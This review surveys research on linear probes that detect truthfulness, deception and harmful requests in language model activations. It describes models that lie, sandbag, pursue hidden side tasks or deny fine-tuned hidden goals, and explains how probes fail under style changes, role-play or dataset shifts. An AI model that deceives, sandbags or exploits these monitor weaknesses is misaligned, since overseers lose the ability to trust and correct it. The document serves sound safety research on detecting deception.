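A probe can also fail when the text changes but the facts stay the same. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements and reused the layer that had worked best on the originals. They conclude that a model's representation of truthfulness relies on superficial resemblance. They measured how unfamiliar each altered statement was using the model's perplexity, which is high for improbable text. This again raises Marks and Tegmark's worry that text probability and truth are hard to separate.

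In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) found that probes transferred well between short conversations that ended with a lie, but poorly to longer ones in which the lie came earlier. Adding the same key phrase to the end of every conversation improved transfer significantly. A fixed final question also helped contrast-consistent search on the quirky models.

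Poulis and colleagues studied instructions and difficulty together. They used three kinds of statement:

- simple facts about cities, in plain form, negated, or two joined by "and"
- counting statements, such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by a list
- equations with one, two or three arithmetic operations

They presented each statement either alone or between a question, such as "Is the following correct?", and the cue "Answer:". For simple facts, the probe directions with and without instructions were almost at right angles, but the directions for different instructions were similar.

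At layer 25, a probe trained on one-operation equations without instructions had a mean AUROC of 0.96 on the simple facts, and 1.0 with instructions. Instructions made a larger difference for two-operation equations, where transfer was weak without them but reached 0.96 with them. A probe trained on arithmetic can't have learnt anything about cities, so the model must share some representation of correctness between the two tasks. Asking about correctness seems to strengthen that representation.

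In control prompts, replacing the question with random words or a request to read the sentence, while keeping "Answer:", left transfer about the same as without instructions. Keeping the question but dropping the word "Answer" left the probe directions close to those without instructions. The improvement therefore seems to depend on the question and the cue together. The effect differed in the two Gemma models, where transfer improved mainly from counting statements to simple facts, so the arithmetic result may not hold for other model families.

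Instructions did not help with the harder problems. A probe trained on lists of two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on lists of five, compared with 0.82 for a probe trained on lists of five. The statements about two cities allowed a shortcut, because the model could check each city separately without counting. Once the lists had three cities, even probes trained and tested on the same task dropped from nearly perfect to about 0.8. A probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three.

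Poulis and colleagues describe the activations for true and false statements as increasingly entangled on these harder tasks. For counting, the 0.82 shows that the activations held some information that the transferred probe missed. For three-operation equations, a probe trained on the same task with the question about correctness reached only 0.59. The model may not have worked out whether the equation was right, in which case no probe could read the answer. The researchers didn't compare the probes with the model's own answers, which would help to distinguish these cases. They acknowledge that harder statements were longer.

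### Several truth directions at once

Ying and colleagues propose that both sides are partly right, because a model has some truth directions that work in every domain, some that work in a few, and some that work in only one. A probe trained on one domain mixes them, much as the probe trained on affirmative statements mixed two directions in the worked example.

They tested this mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Their FLEED dataset has five types of truth:

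- fictional, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- logical, such as inferences from "if" statements
- empirical, such as the boiling point of water
- ethical, where the label is whether a judgement about an action is right
- definitional, such as "A triangle has three sides"

The researchers adapted the ethical examples from an existing dataset. For each of the other types, they had the language model Gemini 3 Pro write about 600 true statements and 600 false counterparts, which they checked by hand.

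A second dataset contains sycophantic lies. The researchers first asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and related subjects to get its own answers. They then repeated each question with a biography of an expert user who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the switch as a lie and paired it with a case in which the same user preferred the model's original answer. The model agrees with the user in both cases, so a probe can't succeed by detecting agreement.

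In a third dataset, the model was told to pretend to be a dishonest person making statements about the world. Ying and colleagues labelled true statements in this setting as lies, because such statements violate what the user expects.

Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 in its own domain. Probes trained on one FLEED type worked well on the other four. For example, the definitional probe reached 0.99 on empirical statements. But these probes scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lies. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on each of them.

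Reversed labels alone do not explain the low score on expectation-inverted lies. If the probes had tracked literal truth, their AUROC would have been near 0, but it was 0.55. Relabelling the statements by literal truth changes this to 0.45, which is no better. A probe trained on the inverted lies scored about 0.28 on FLEED, so it had partly learnt to classify literally true statements as lies.

The joint probe may be a useful measure of honesty, but it doesn't measure literal truth, because to do well on both FLEED and the inverted set it must rate a true statement as honest after one prompt and as a lie after another. Its training data also included both difficult kinds of lie, so its success on them doesn't show that it would detect a new kind. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) found that many existing probes fail when a model plays a character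 with false beliefs.

### Comparing and separating the directions

Azizian and colleagues treated low cosine similarity as evidence that tasks have separate truth directions. Ying and colleagues object that ordinary cosine similarity counts every direction equally, including thousands along which the activations barely vary. They use instead

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}},$$

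where $w_A$ and $w_B$ are the probe directions and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the test data.

The two measures can give opposite results. Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated coordinates, with variances of 1 and 0.0001, and the probe directions are $(1,10)$ and $(1,-10)$. Their ordinary cosine similarity is $-99/101\approx-0.98$. The corrected similarity is $0.99/1.01\approx0.98$, because the second coordinate, where the directions have opposite signs, varies too little to affect either probe's score much.

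Across pairs of domains, the corrected similarity explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary similarity. The 98% is less surprising given that the corrected similarity is exactly the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If one probe ranks those data well, another whose scores correlate with it will rank them well too. Computing the similarity also requires a probe trained on the test domain, so it can't predict transfer to a domain without labels. The corrected similarity weakens the argument based on near-right angles between probes, but not Azizian and colleagues' direct evidence of failed transfer.

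Ying and colleagues developed Stratified INLP to separate general from specific directions. They trained a probe on all domains, removed its direction from the activations, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated. This gave five general directions. The first had accuracies ranging from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test about insider trading. They next removed directions shared by smaller groups of domains, and finally trained probes on each domain separately. These probes were still accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others.

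In a second experiment, they erased everything that linearly predicted one FLEED type and retrained the probes for the other types. Each new probe was still perfect in its own domain but transferred to only some of the others. This supports the claim that some directions are shared by only a few domains.

A direction that predicts truth in only one domain could also be a shortcut. Gemini may have left traces in the false statements it wrote, as crowd workers did in SNLI, and a probe could detect those traces. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their generated datasets may contain spurious features.

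Their causal test gives some evidence that the specific directions are more than that. They added each direction to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations while it processed 1,024 factual questions, and measured the log probability of the correct answer minus that of a wrong answer of the same type. The specific directions raised this difference by 0.05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. The effects were larger when the model already favoured the correct answer and minimal when it favoured the wrong one, so the directions changed the model's confidence without correcting its mistakes.

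Ying and colleagues suggest that the general direction may combine specific directions in a way that a probe can read but the model doesn't use. Another possible reason is that the test covered only factual questions, while the general direction also reflected sycophancy. The sycophancy-specific direction reduced the difference even more than the general one did.

### Post-training and sycophantic lies

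Ying and colleagues also compared chat models with their base models. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes trained on the four FLEED types other than ethics detected sycophantic lies with an AUROC of 0.74 in the base version and 0.62 in the chat version. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC fell from 0.74 to 0.59. Ying and colleagues conclude that post-training moves sycophantic lying away from other kinds of falsehood, and suggest this may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic.

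The explanation is plausible, but the comparison shows only that the two changes occur together. In two pairs of Qwen models, the drop appeared only when the researchers used a stronger penalty on the probe's weights. Difficulty may also contribute to the low scores, since the sycophancy dataset uses exam questions while the FLEED statements are simple. Testing the same probes on the exam questions without the user's opinion would show how much of the failure comes from difficulty. Transfer was below 0.75 even in the base models, so developers who want to detect sycophantic lies still need to include examples in the probe's training data.

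## Deception probes across kinds of deception

A truth probe scores whether a statement is true, regardless of who wrote it. Developers would also like a deception probe, which would detect that a model is trying to mislead someone even when nobody can check what the model writes. Researchers usually train such probes on lies they instructed a model to tell. But developers worry about deception nobody asked for, such as a model hiding what it has done or deliberately failing a test. A useful probe therefore has to transfer from instructed lies to uninstructed deception.

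### Probes trained on instructed lies

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues introduced the standard method in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). They presented simple factual statements as the model's own answers under two system prompts (the instructions that come before a conversation), one telling the model to be honest and the other to be dishonest. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two prompts from the model's activations. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues used the same method in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) and left out the last five tokens of every answer. The activations then stop before the statement becomes true or false, for example at "The blue whale is the", so the probe can't succeed by detecting whether the statement is true.

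Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested their probes on role-play, insider trading and sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test of ability. In the insider-trading scenario, the model acts as a trading bot that receives a confidential tip. If it trades on the tip against company policy, its manager asks whether it had inside information. Jayabahu (2026) reports in *The Truth Was Never Gone* that the probes' AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

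Even scores this high don't show that a probe could monitor a deployed model, because deception is probably rare in deployment. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is deceptive, and a probe catches every deceptive answer but flags 1% of the honest ones. It raises about ten false alarms for every deceptive answer it catches. Natarajan and colleagues report that the original probe sometimes flagged completely honest answers, and that later work found it often flagged fiction and role-play. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), similar probes gave high scores to one sandbagging model but failed on another, and unrelated behaviours set off false alarms.

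### Failed lies and changes of style

The training labels record which prompt the model received, so a probe could score perfectly by detecting the prompt. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) provides evidence that this happens. Kumar had four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, answer 1,000 factual questions both honestly and under instructions to lie. Probes trained on these answers had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on new questions.

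However, the model was still correct in 29 to 41% of the supposedly deceptive answers. For the largest model, the probe's AUROC was 1.000 when the lie succeeded and 0.998 when it failed. The check for a successful lie was crude, and counted an answer that named World War II as a lie because the reference answer was "WWII". But since both scores are nearly perfect, almost every answer under the deceptive prompt must have scored higher than the honest ones, whether it was false or not. Kumar concludes that the probe detects the deceptive prompt or the intention it creates, and can't distinguish successful deception from failed deception.

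Kumar then asked the models to answer in eight styles, such as a pirate's or a robot's, again both honestly and deceptively. The average AUROC fell to 0.759 for the 4-billion-parameter model and to 0.485 for the largest. He suggests that larger models follow style instructions more faithfully, which overwrites the cues the probe had learnt.

To fix this, Kumar added four of the styles to the training data and tested the probe on the other four. The table shows the results for the largest model.

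| Training data | Layer | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answers | 27 | 0.485 |
| Plain answers | 34 | 0.921 |
| Plain answers and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

The choice of layer seems to matter much more than the narrow training data to which Kumar attributes the original failure. The plain probe scored 0.436 higher at layer 34 than at layer 27, while training on varied styles added only 0.062 at layer 34. Kumar selected layer 34 while training with the added styles, so varied data may still have helped to find it. A developer who can't collect varied data for training could at least use a few styles to choose the layer.

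### Scores below chance

Kumar also tested transfer between three kinds of deception: the instructed lies, role-play, and a set of answers that contradict what the model appeared to believe. The table shows AUROCs for the largest model.

| Trained on | Instructed lies | Role-play | Contradicted beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed lies | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
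| Contradicted beliefs | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The exact values are uncertain because Kumar's follow-up analysis reports an average transfer score of 0.60, while the six scores here average 0.42. An AUROC of 0.15 still shows that the activations contain information that separates the two classes, because reversing the probe's scores would give 0.85.

Jayabahu shows how a probe can end up reversed. In his game, the system prompt gives the model a secret bit, 0 or 1, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and flip for a rival. If researchers train a probe for the true bit only on conversations with allies, the true bit always matches the expected answer, so the probe could learn either one, just as the probe trained on male professors and female nurses could learn gender or occupation. A probe that learned the expected answer would give the wrong bit in conversations with rivals.

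In conversations with rivals, the true bit and the expected answer are always opposites. If the probe's AUROC for the true bit is $a$, its AUROC for the expected answer must be

$$1 - a,$$

because swapping the labels reverses every comparison between a positive and a negative example. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to every rival. The probe trained on allies then had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true bit at the final layer, and so 0.994 for the expected answer.

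A probe trained on both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 on the same activations, so a score as far below chance as 0.006 isn't evidence that the truth is missing from them. This second probe had about twice as many examples, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may have read a retained copy of it. The result therefore doesn't show that a model would keep track of a truth it had to work out.

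Retraining a probe for each new prompt can also give misleading results. With one version of the instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, a newly trained probe had an AUROC of 0.080 on rivals, while a probe trained on another version had an AUROC of 0.986 on the same examples. Both probes were perfectly accurate on allies, so a test on honest conversations could not have revealed the difference.

Jayabahu doesn't claim that this explains earlier failures of deception probes. Testing that would require training a probe, for each failure, on examples where the competing labels differ.

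### Choosing principal components

If the information is present but the probe uses the wrong direction, limiting the directions it can use might help. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, tried this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained a logistic regression on role-play answers and tested it on three datasets from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. They averaged each answer's activations over all its tokens.

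The role-play probe had an AUROC of 0.874 on insider-trading confirmations, 0.706 on insider-trading reports and 0.606 on sandbagging. Yoo and Skapars tested whether missing information explained the lower scores by training new probes on the target data, using only the top 100 principal components of the role-play activations. These probes reached 0.869 on sandbagging and 0.936 and 0.950 on the two insider-trading datasets. The components therefore contained enough information to classify the target data, but the role-play probe had learnt a direction that didn't transfer well.

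They next searched for components on which a role-play probe would transfer. Starting with none of the 100 components, they added one at a time. At each step, they trained a probe on role-play data with each candidate added and kept the one that gave the best AUROC on the target data. They stopped when no further component improved the AUROC by more than 0.001, which happened after an average of 15 components for reports, 8 for confirmations and 14 for sandbagging.

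Yoo and Skapars used target labels to choose which components the probe could use, but trained its weights only on role-play. They selected the components on four fifths of the target data and measured the AUROC on the remaining fifth, so the high scores don't come merely from fitting the test examples. The scores do depend on labels that a developer facing a new kind of deception wouldn't have, so Yoo and Skapars treat them as an upper bound on what selection without target labels could achieve. The true bound may be higher, because a search that adds one component at a time can miss the best combination.

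Simple rules for choosing components did not work on the harder datasets. On confirmations, taking the components with the most variance did about as well as the search, but it did much worse on reports and sandbagging. This fits the earlier argument for whitening, that a direction's variance is a poor guide to whether the probe should use it. Taking the components with the largest weights in the role-play probe did no better than using all the activations.

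More surprisingly, using the components that mattered most to a probe trained on the target data gave an AUROC below 0.5 on sandbagging. One possible reason is that a component's correlation with deception can change sign between datasets. For example, a component might be high for deceptive role-play answers but low for sandbagged ones. It would separate honest from deceptive answers in both datasets, but a probe that learned its weight from role-play would apply it with the wrong sign on sandbagging.

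Yoo and Skapars then used language models to choose components. For each component, a model read the eight role-play examples with the highest values and the eight with the lowest, and described how the two groups differed. A judge model rated from 1 to 10 how well that distinction would apply elsewhere. No component scored above 6, so they kept the 19 that scored 6 in each of two runs.

| Components available to the role-play probe | Insider-trading reports | Sandbagging |
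|---|---|---|
| All activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Chosen with target labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |

The language model's choice of components closed 78% of the gap between the first and last rows for reports, but only 25% for sandbagging. It made little difference on confirmations, where the original probe already did well. A probe on the other 81 components did worse on all three datasets, so the language model's choice was useful. The method resembles SHIFT, in which a person decides which features a probe may use, but a principal component can mix several meanings and may be harder to describe.

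The experiment on one small model shows that a poor transfer score doesn't prove the information is missing, and that a role-play probe can sometimes work on other deception if it uses the right components. It doesn't show how often this happens, since it covers only one model, all the training data came from a single role-play dataset, and two of the three test datasets share a scenario. The researchers also read only layer 15, which Ying and colleagues had found to transfer best in this model. A developer can try the language model's selection without any new labels, but the sandbagging result gives little reason to rely on it.

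### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues propose matching the probe to the kind of deception a developer expects. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different system prompts, facts, layers and tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, while the facts explained 2.5% and the layer 2.7%. Results for Llama 3.3 70B were similar. The researchers conclude that the probes capture an intention to deceive rather than the content of the statements. That is plausible, but a probe that detected the wording of the prompt would produce the same pattern.

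They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, concealment and lying under pressure, and tested the probes on ten datasets. Some came from Liars' Bench, a collection covering six kinds of lie. Others came from MASK, a benchmark that first elicits a model's beliefs and then pressures the model to contradict them. The table shows AUROCs for the standard prompts and for the prompt pair that did best on each dataset.

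| Dataset | Standard prompts | Best matching prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Lies in a persuasion game | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating an earlier lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| Average of all ten | 0.689 | 0.797 |

The scores in the right-hand column are too high because the researchers used the test results to pick the best pair. Picking the highest of many noisy scores produces an apparent improvement even when no probe is better. For known facts, just reversing the standard probe would give 0.626. When the researchers instead chose a single probe using a few examples from three of the datasets, the average rose only to 0.721. They also generated artificial data where the kind of deception was known in advance, and the matching probe often beat the standard one on this data. This is stronger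 evidence for targeted probes than the table, but a developer still has to guess which kind of deception will occur.

In contrast, Nyoma (2026), in *Rift*, claims that deception leaves a signature shared across models, formats and languages. One version of it needs no training. Let $H$ be the matrix of activations at one layer, with a row for each token, and let $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ be its singular values, which measure how far the activations spread along each of the matrix's main directions. The *residual rank* is

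$$1 - \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{8} \sigma_i}{\sum_i \sigma_i},$$

the share of the total that lies outside the eight largest. On every question tested in three small instruction-tuned models, it was higher when the model told an instructed lie than when it answered honestly.

Residual rank also depends on text length, and the prompts that asked for lies were longer. If all singular values were equal, a text of 10 tokens would have a residual rank of 0.2 and a text of 20 tokens would have 0.6. Nyoma therefore padded the honest prompts for one model with repeated "Note:" until the lengths matched. This raised the honest average from 0.160 to 0.179, but the average for lies was 0.238, and the lie still scored higher on all 20 questions.

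The number of tokens therefore doesn't explain the whole gap, although padding closed about a quarter of it. Repeated filler probably produces similar activations each time and so adds less to the residual rank than ordinary words would. Padding with varied text, or with an honest role-play of the same length, would be a stricter control.

Nyoma also trained linear probes that work across models. Different models have different activation spaces, so he represented each text by how similar its activations were to those of 48 fixed reference prompts. A probe trained on one model could then score texts in another. The average AUROC for transfer between three model families was 0.933, and it fell to 0.821 when the way of requesting the lie also changed.

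With matched lengths, transfer between Qwen2.5 and SmolLM2 stayed at 0.87 to 0.90. But transfer from Qwen2.5 to Phi-3 fell from 0.96 to almost 0, and Nyoma could not tell whether length or the filler itself caused the drop. Only one pair that passed the control therefore supports the claim about different model families. A probe trained on English lies had an AUROC of 1.000 in four other languages, and this result held under the control. That test used one 1.5-billion-parameter model and questions about capital cities. A probe that detected the request to play a fictional game could also have passed, since multilingual models may represent the same request similarly in several languages.

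The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Nyoma tested short falsehoods that he prompted or fine-tuned the models to tell. The standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues also did well on one dataset of prompted lies, with an AUROC of 0.984. Their evidence for using several probes comes from sandbagging and from lies under pressure, which Nyoma's experiments barely cover. Ying and colleagues' spectrum of general and specific truth directions would allow for both results.

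### Deciding what counts as deception

All of these scores are valid only if the labels are right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that researchers have enough reliable examples of strategic deception, in which a system tries to create a false belief to achieve a goal.

Some misleading behaviour is only a reflex. An opossum plays dead by instinct, and a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may just be responding to the name. To distinguish a reflex from a strategy, researchers have to change what the other party knows or believes and see whether the behaviour changes accordingly. A model that gives a false answer because it is mistaken is not lying.

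Role-play is harder to rule out. In one MASK example, the model is a secret service agent whose facility may have had a security breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but added stage directions about its posture and gaze. MASK would label this dishonest, although the model may have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked several models how plausible such prompts were, most rated them well below prompts from real users. The model may also be role-playing in the insider-trading scenario, which tells it to act as a trading bot called Alpha.

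A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then found it very difficult to get the model to say otherwise. When they used a MASK prompt instead, telling Gemini to stop role-playing almost always worked. They conclude that the Qwen prompt probably changed Gemini's beliefs about its identity, so its claim to be Qwen may have been sincere.

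Labelling role-play as deception can make a worse probe score higher. Suppose 30% of the answers labelled deceptive are really role-play, and a perfect detector of strategic deception scores the role-play like honest answers. It ranks the other 70% above every honest answer and does no better than chance on the role-play, so its AUROC is $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.5 = 0.85$. A probe that ranks both role-play and strategic deception above every honest answer would score 1.0, so someone choosing by AUROC would prefer it despite its false alarms on role-play.

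Smith and colleagues considered using a model's chain of thought, its written reasoning, to decide which answers are deceptive. This works when the model writes down its plan. But it labels any unwritten deception as honest, and a probe trained or tested on such labels may detect only talk of deceiving. Researchers could instead look for statements that the model believes to be false, whatever its motive. These are easier to label, but role-play and changed beliefs still cause problems. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might generalise to strategic ones, but argue that nobody can yet test whether it does.

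### Training on text the model did not write

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on answers they supplied, which is convenient because the same text can be used with any model. But a model that reads a false answer it didn't write may represent the text as surprising or mistaken, without representing any intention to lie. The probe could then learn a cue that is missing when the model writes its own lies.

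Mixing text the model wrote with text from elsewhere can create a different shortcut. If most honest examples are the model's own and most deceptive ones come from elsewhere, the probe can do well by detecting who wrote the text, just as a disease classifier can do well by detecting which hospital the data came from. Researchers can avoid this by including both kinds of text under each label.

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) took this precaution with a dataset of 163,016 conversations from 28 sources. Half of the conversations contain a knowing falsehood. Most are existing conversations to which the researchers added a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a true or false reply. The conversation usually shows whether the reply is true, so the labels don't depend on the model. Most of the models they probed had written none of the text.

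The researchers tested the probes on agents, models that carry out tasks with software tools. Some agents had instructions to pursue a hidden side task while doing the user's work. After each step, the researchers inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". The probe could then score a true or false claim about a harmful action instead of the action itself.

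On SHADE-Arena, one of two sets of agent tasks, the best probe for Qwen3.5-397B had an AUROC of 0.987, compared with 0.977 for the best monitor that read only the agent's visible actions. When each method's cut-off was set to flag 1% of innocent steps, one of the probes caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the harmful steps than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. The researchers set those cut-offs on the test data, so a deployed probe might raise more false alarms.

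The comparison is somewhat uneven because the monitors could not see the system prompt with the hidden task, while the probe read activations from a model that had received it. But the innocent steps included those the agent took before it began the side task, so the probe could not have scored so high by detecting the instruction alone.

These results show that training on other models' text can work when the dataset is large and varied. Performance on SHADE-Arena was still improving at 153,000 examples. The results don't show that the mismatch is harmless, because Hollinsworth and colleagues did not compare their probes with ones trained on an equal amount of each model's own text.

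The researchers also tested lies that nobody could identify from the conversation alone. On politically sensitive questions compiled by Casademunt and colleagues, every type of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 for all models except the smallest. The scores cover only answers that a judge model rated clearly false or clearly true, so borderline cases would probably be harder. The result is more relevant than another test on instructed lies because no prompt told these censored models to lie.

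The last experiment used eight models that researchers had fine-tuned to pursue a hidden goal and deny it. The probes had to distinguish these false denials from honest denials of goals the model didn't have. AUROCs were between 0.904 and 0.997 for five of the models, but only 0.63 for one trained to underperform at maths. Simply comparing the probabilities the model gave to admitting and denying a lie worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for one of the best types of probe.

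Hollinsworth and colleagues argue that the maths model may not have believed it had the hidden goal, in which case its denial wasn't a lie. They support this by showing that the probe's AUROC rose to 0.93 once the conversation contained an example of the model underperforming. Their explanation may be right, but it illustrates the problem that Smith and colleagues describe. When a probe and a label disagree, researchers need independent evidence of what the model believes to tell which is wrong.

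## Probes for harmful requests on unseen datasets

Harmful requests are easier to label than deception, because people can usually judge a request by reading it, without knowing what the model believes. A probe for them also adds little computation, since the model already computes the activations. But many datasets of harmful requests contain no harmless ones, so researchers often take harmless examples from other datasets, and the probe can then score well by telling the datasets apart.

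### Probes that scored 98% and missed new datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven open language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was a support vector machine that took the last token's activations in the final layer as input. The harmful training examples came from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a dataset of everyday instructions.

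The probes were more than 98% accurate on new examples from the datasets used for training. Accuracy was lower on three datasets that were not in the training data. It was 79 to 95% on Dolly, another dataset of everyday instructions, but only 0 to 43% on HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain only harmful requests.

A classifier that only counted words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes in-distribution, with accuracies of 84 to 100%. As with the hypothesis-only classifiers for sentence inference, this shows that vocabulary is enough to separate the datasets, but not that the probes relied on it.

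To find out what the probes had learnt, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of requests with harmless words while keeping the grammar and length. "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes correctly classified only 8 to 37% of the new versions as harmless. When GPT-4o paraphrased these versions, accuracy rose to between 83 and 100%. The probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

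These tests are good evidence that the probes relied on phrasing and particular words. The exact percentages are less reliable, because some of the rewritten requests may have been nearly meaningless. For example, the instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes".

Wang and colleagues go further and call this kind of learning "inherent to the probing paradigm". Their experiments don't support that, because the training data contained no harmless requests phrased like the harmful ones, just as the occupation probe's training data contained no male nurses. Adding harmless rewrites of one dataset to the training data and testing on rewrites of another would show whether a probe can do better. The models could evidently tell harmful requests from harmless ones, because three of them correctly classified 96.5 to 100% of the requests in four datasets when the researchers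 asked them directly.

*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Its probes clearly beat a words-only classifier on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of this advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts, where the probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Changing the model affected performance less than changing the prompts. Probes trained on a base model ranked requests about as well on two later versions of it, although the direction for harmful requests had rotated by up to 35 degrees.

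### A shifted cut-off or a lost ranking

On a dataset with only harmful requests, accuracy is the share of requests that score above the cut-off, so an accuracy between 0 and 43% doesn't necessarily mean the probe is worse than guessing. Suppose that in a new environment harmless prompts score between −5 and −3, and harmful ones between −2 and −0.5. With a cut-off of 0, the probe misses every harmful request, even though it ranks them all above the harmless prompts. A cut-off of −2.5 would classify every prompt correctly. If the harmful and harmless scores overlapped completely, accuracy on the harmful requests could also be 0%, but no cut-off would separate them.

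If a probe still scores harmful requests above harmless ones in a new environment but its cut-off is in the wrong place, a developer can correct the cut-off with a small sample from that environment. A probe that no longer ranks the requests correctly needs retraining.

Wang and colleagues report only accuracy, but their results limit how good the ranking can be. Suppose a probe flags a share $t$ of the harmful requests and a share $f$ of the harmless prompts. Whenever it flags the harmful member of a pair and not the harmless one, it has ranked the pair correctly. Whenever it does the reverse, it has ranked the pair wrongly. The other pairs could go either way, so

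$$t(1-f) \;\le\; \text{AUROC} \;\le\; 1 - f(1-t).$$

One probe on Gemma-3-27B flagged none of HarmBench's harmful requests but 10.2% of Dolly's harmless prompts. With those rates, its AUROC on the two datasets together could be anywhere from 0 to 0.90. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B flagged 41.7% of AdvBench and 14% of Dolly, so its AUROC could be anywhere from 0.36 to 0.92.

In nine of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench. At that cut-off, it did worse than flagging prompts at random, so a shifted cut-off can't be the whole explanation. The accuracies don't show how much worse the probe became at ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones.

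### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin, who works at the security company Zenity, measured both accuracy and ranking in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) on a larger collection. It combines 18 datasets and contains about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. Besides harmful requests, the malicious prompts include jailbreaks, which use role-play or other tricks to get round a model's safety training, and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material such as emails or tool outputs that an AI agent reads.

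In ordinary cross-validation, a researcher shuffles all the prompts, divides them into five parts, and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four, so every dataset contributes to both training and testing. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, the researcher trains the probe on all datasets except one, tests it on that one, and repeats this for each dataset. The probe can't learn cues that identify only the held-out dataset, because it never trains on that dataset.

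A logistic regression on Llama-3.1-8B's activations had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Three other models scored at least 0.998 in cross-validation and between 0.829 and 0.920 in the leave-one-dataset-out test. Six of the datasets have official test sets, so Fomin could also compare accuracies dataset by dataset.

| Dataset | Accuracy when in the training data | Accuracy when left out |
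|---|---|---|
| Mosscap (attempts to extract a password) | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Enron (harmless emails) | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard (mixed) | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Qualifire (mixed) | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Jayavibhav (mixed) | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Deepset (mixed) | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so the small differences for SafeGuard and Deepset may mean little.

Part of the drop came from the cut-off. The probe gives each prompt a probability of being malicious, and Fomin used 0.5 as the default cut-off. The best cut-off for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, so no single value would suit them all. But the probe also ranked prompts less accurately. Among datasets with both malicious and benign prompts, the AUROC for the left-out dataset ranged from 0.994 on SafeGuard to 0.655 on BIPIA, where the malicious instructions are hidden in emails, code and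 tables.

The overall AUROC of 0.912 mixes the two problems. It compares prompts from all the datasets, but a different probe scored each dataset. If one of these probes tends to give higher scores than another, the overall AUROC falls even if each probe ranks its own dataset perfectly.

HarmBench also seems to have both problems. The probe caught only 42.8% of its requests, compared with 90.8% of AdvBench's. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026), a later paper from Zenity, reports an AUROC of 0.81 for HarmBench's requests against harmless prompts, also on Llama-3.1-8B and with HarmBench left out of training. The two setups differ, but 0.81 suggests that the probe kept much of its ability to rank harmful requests above harmless ones, and that the default cut-off made the failure look worse.

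A leave-one-dataset-out test can still be too easy if a similar dataset remains in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench together, average accuracy on them fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Duplicates may also have helped the probe a little, because 10.5% of the prompts, all of them harmless, appeared in more than one dataset.

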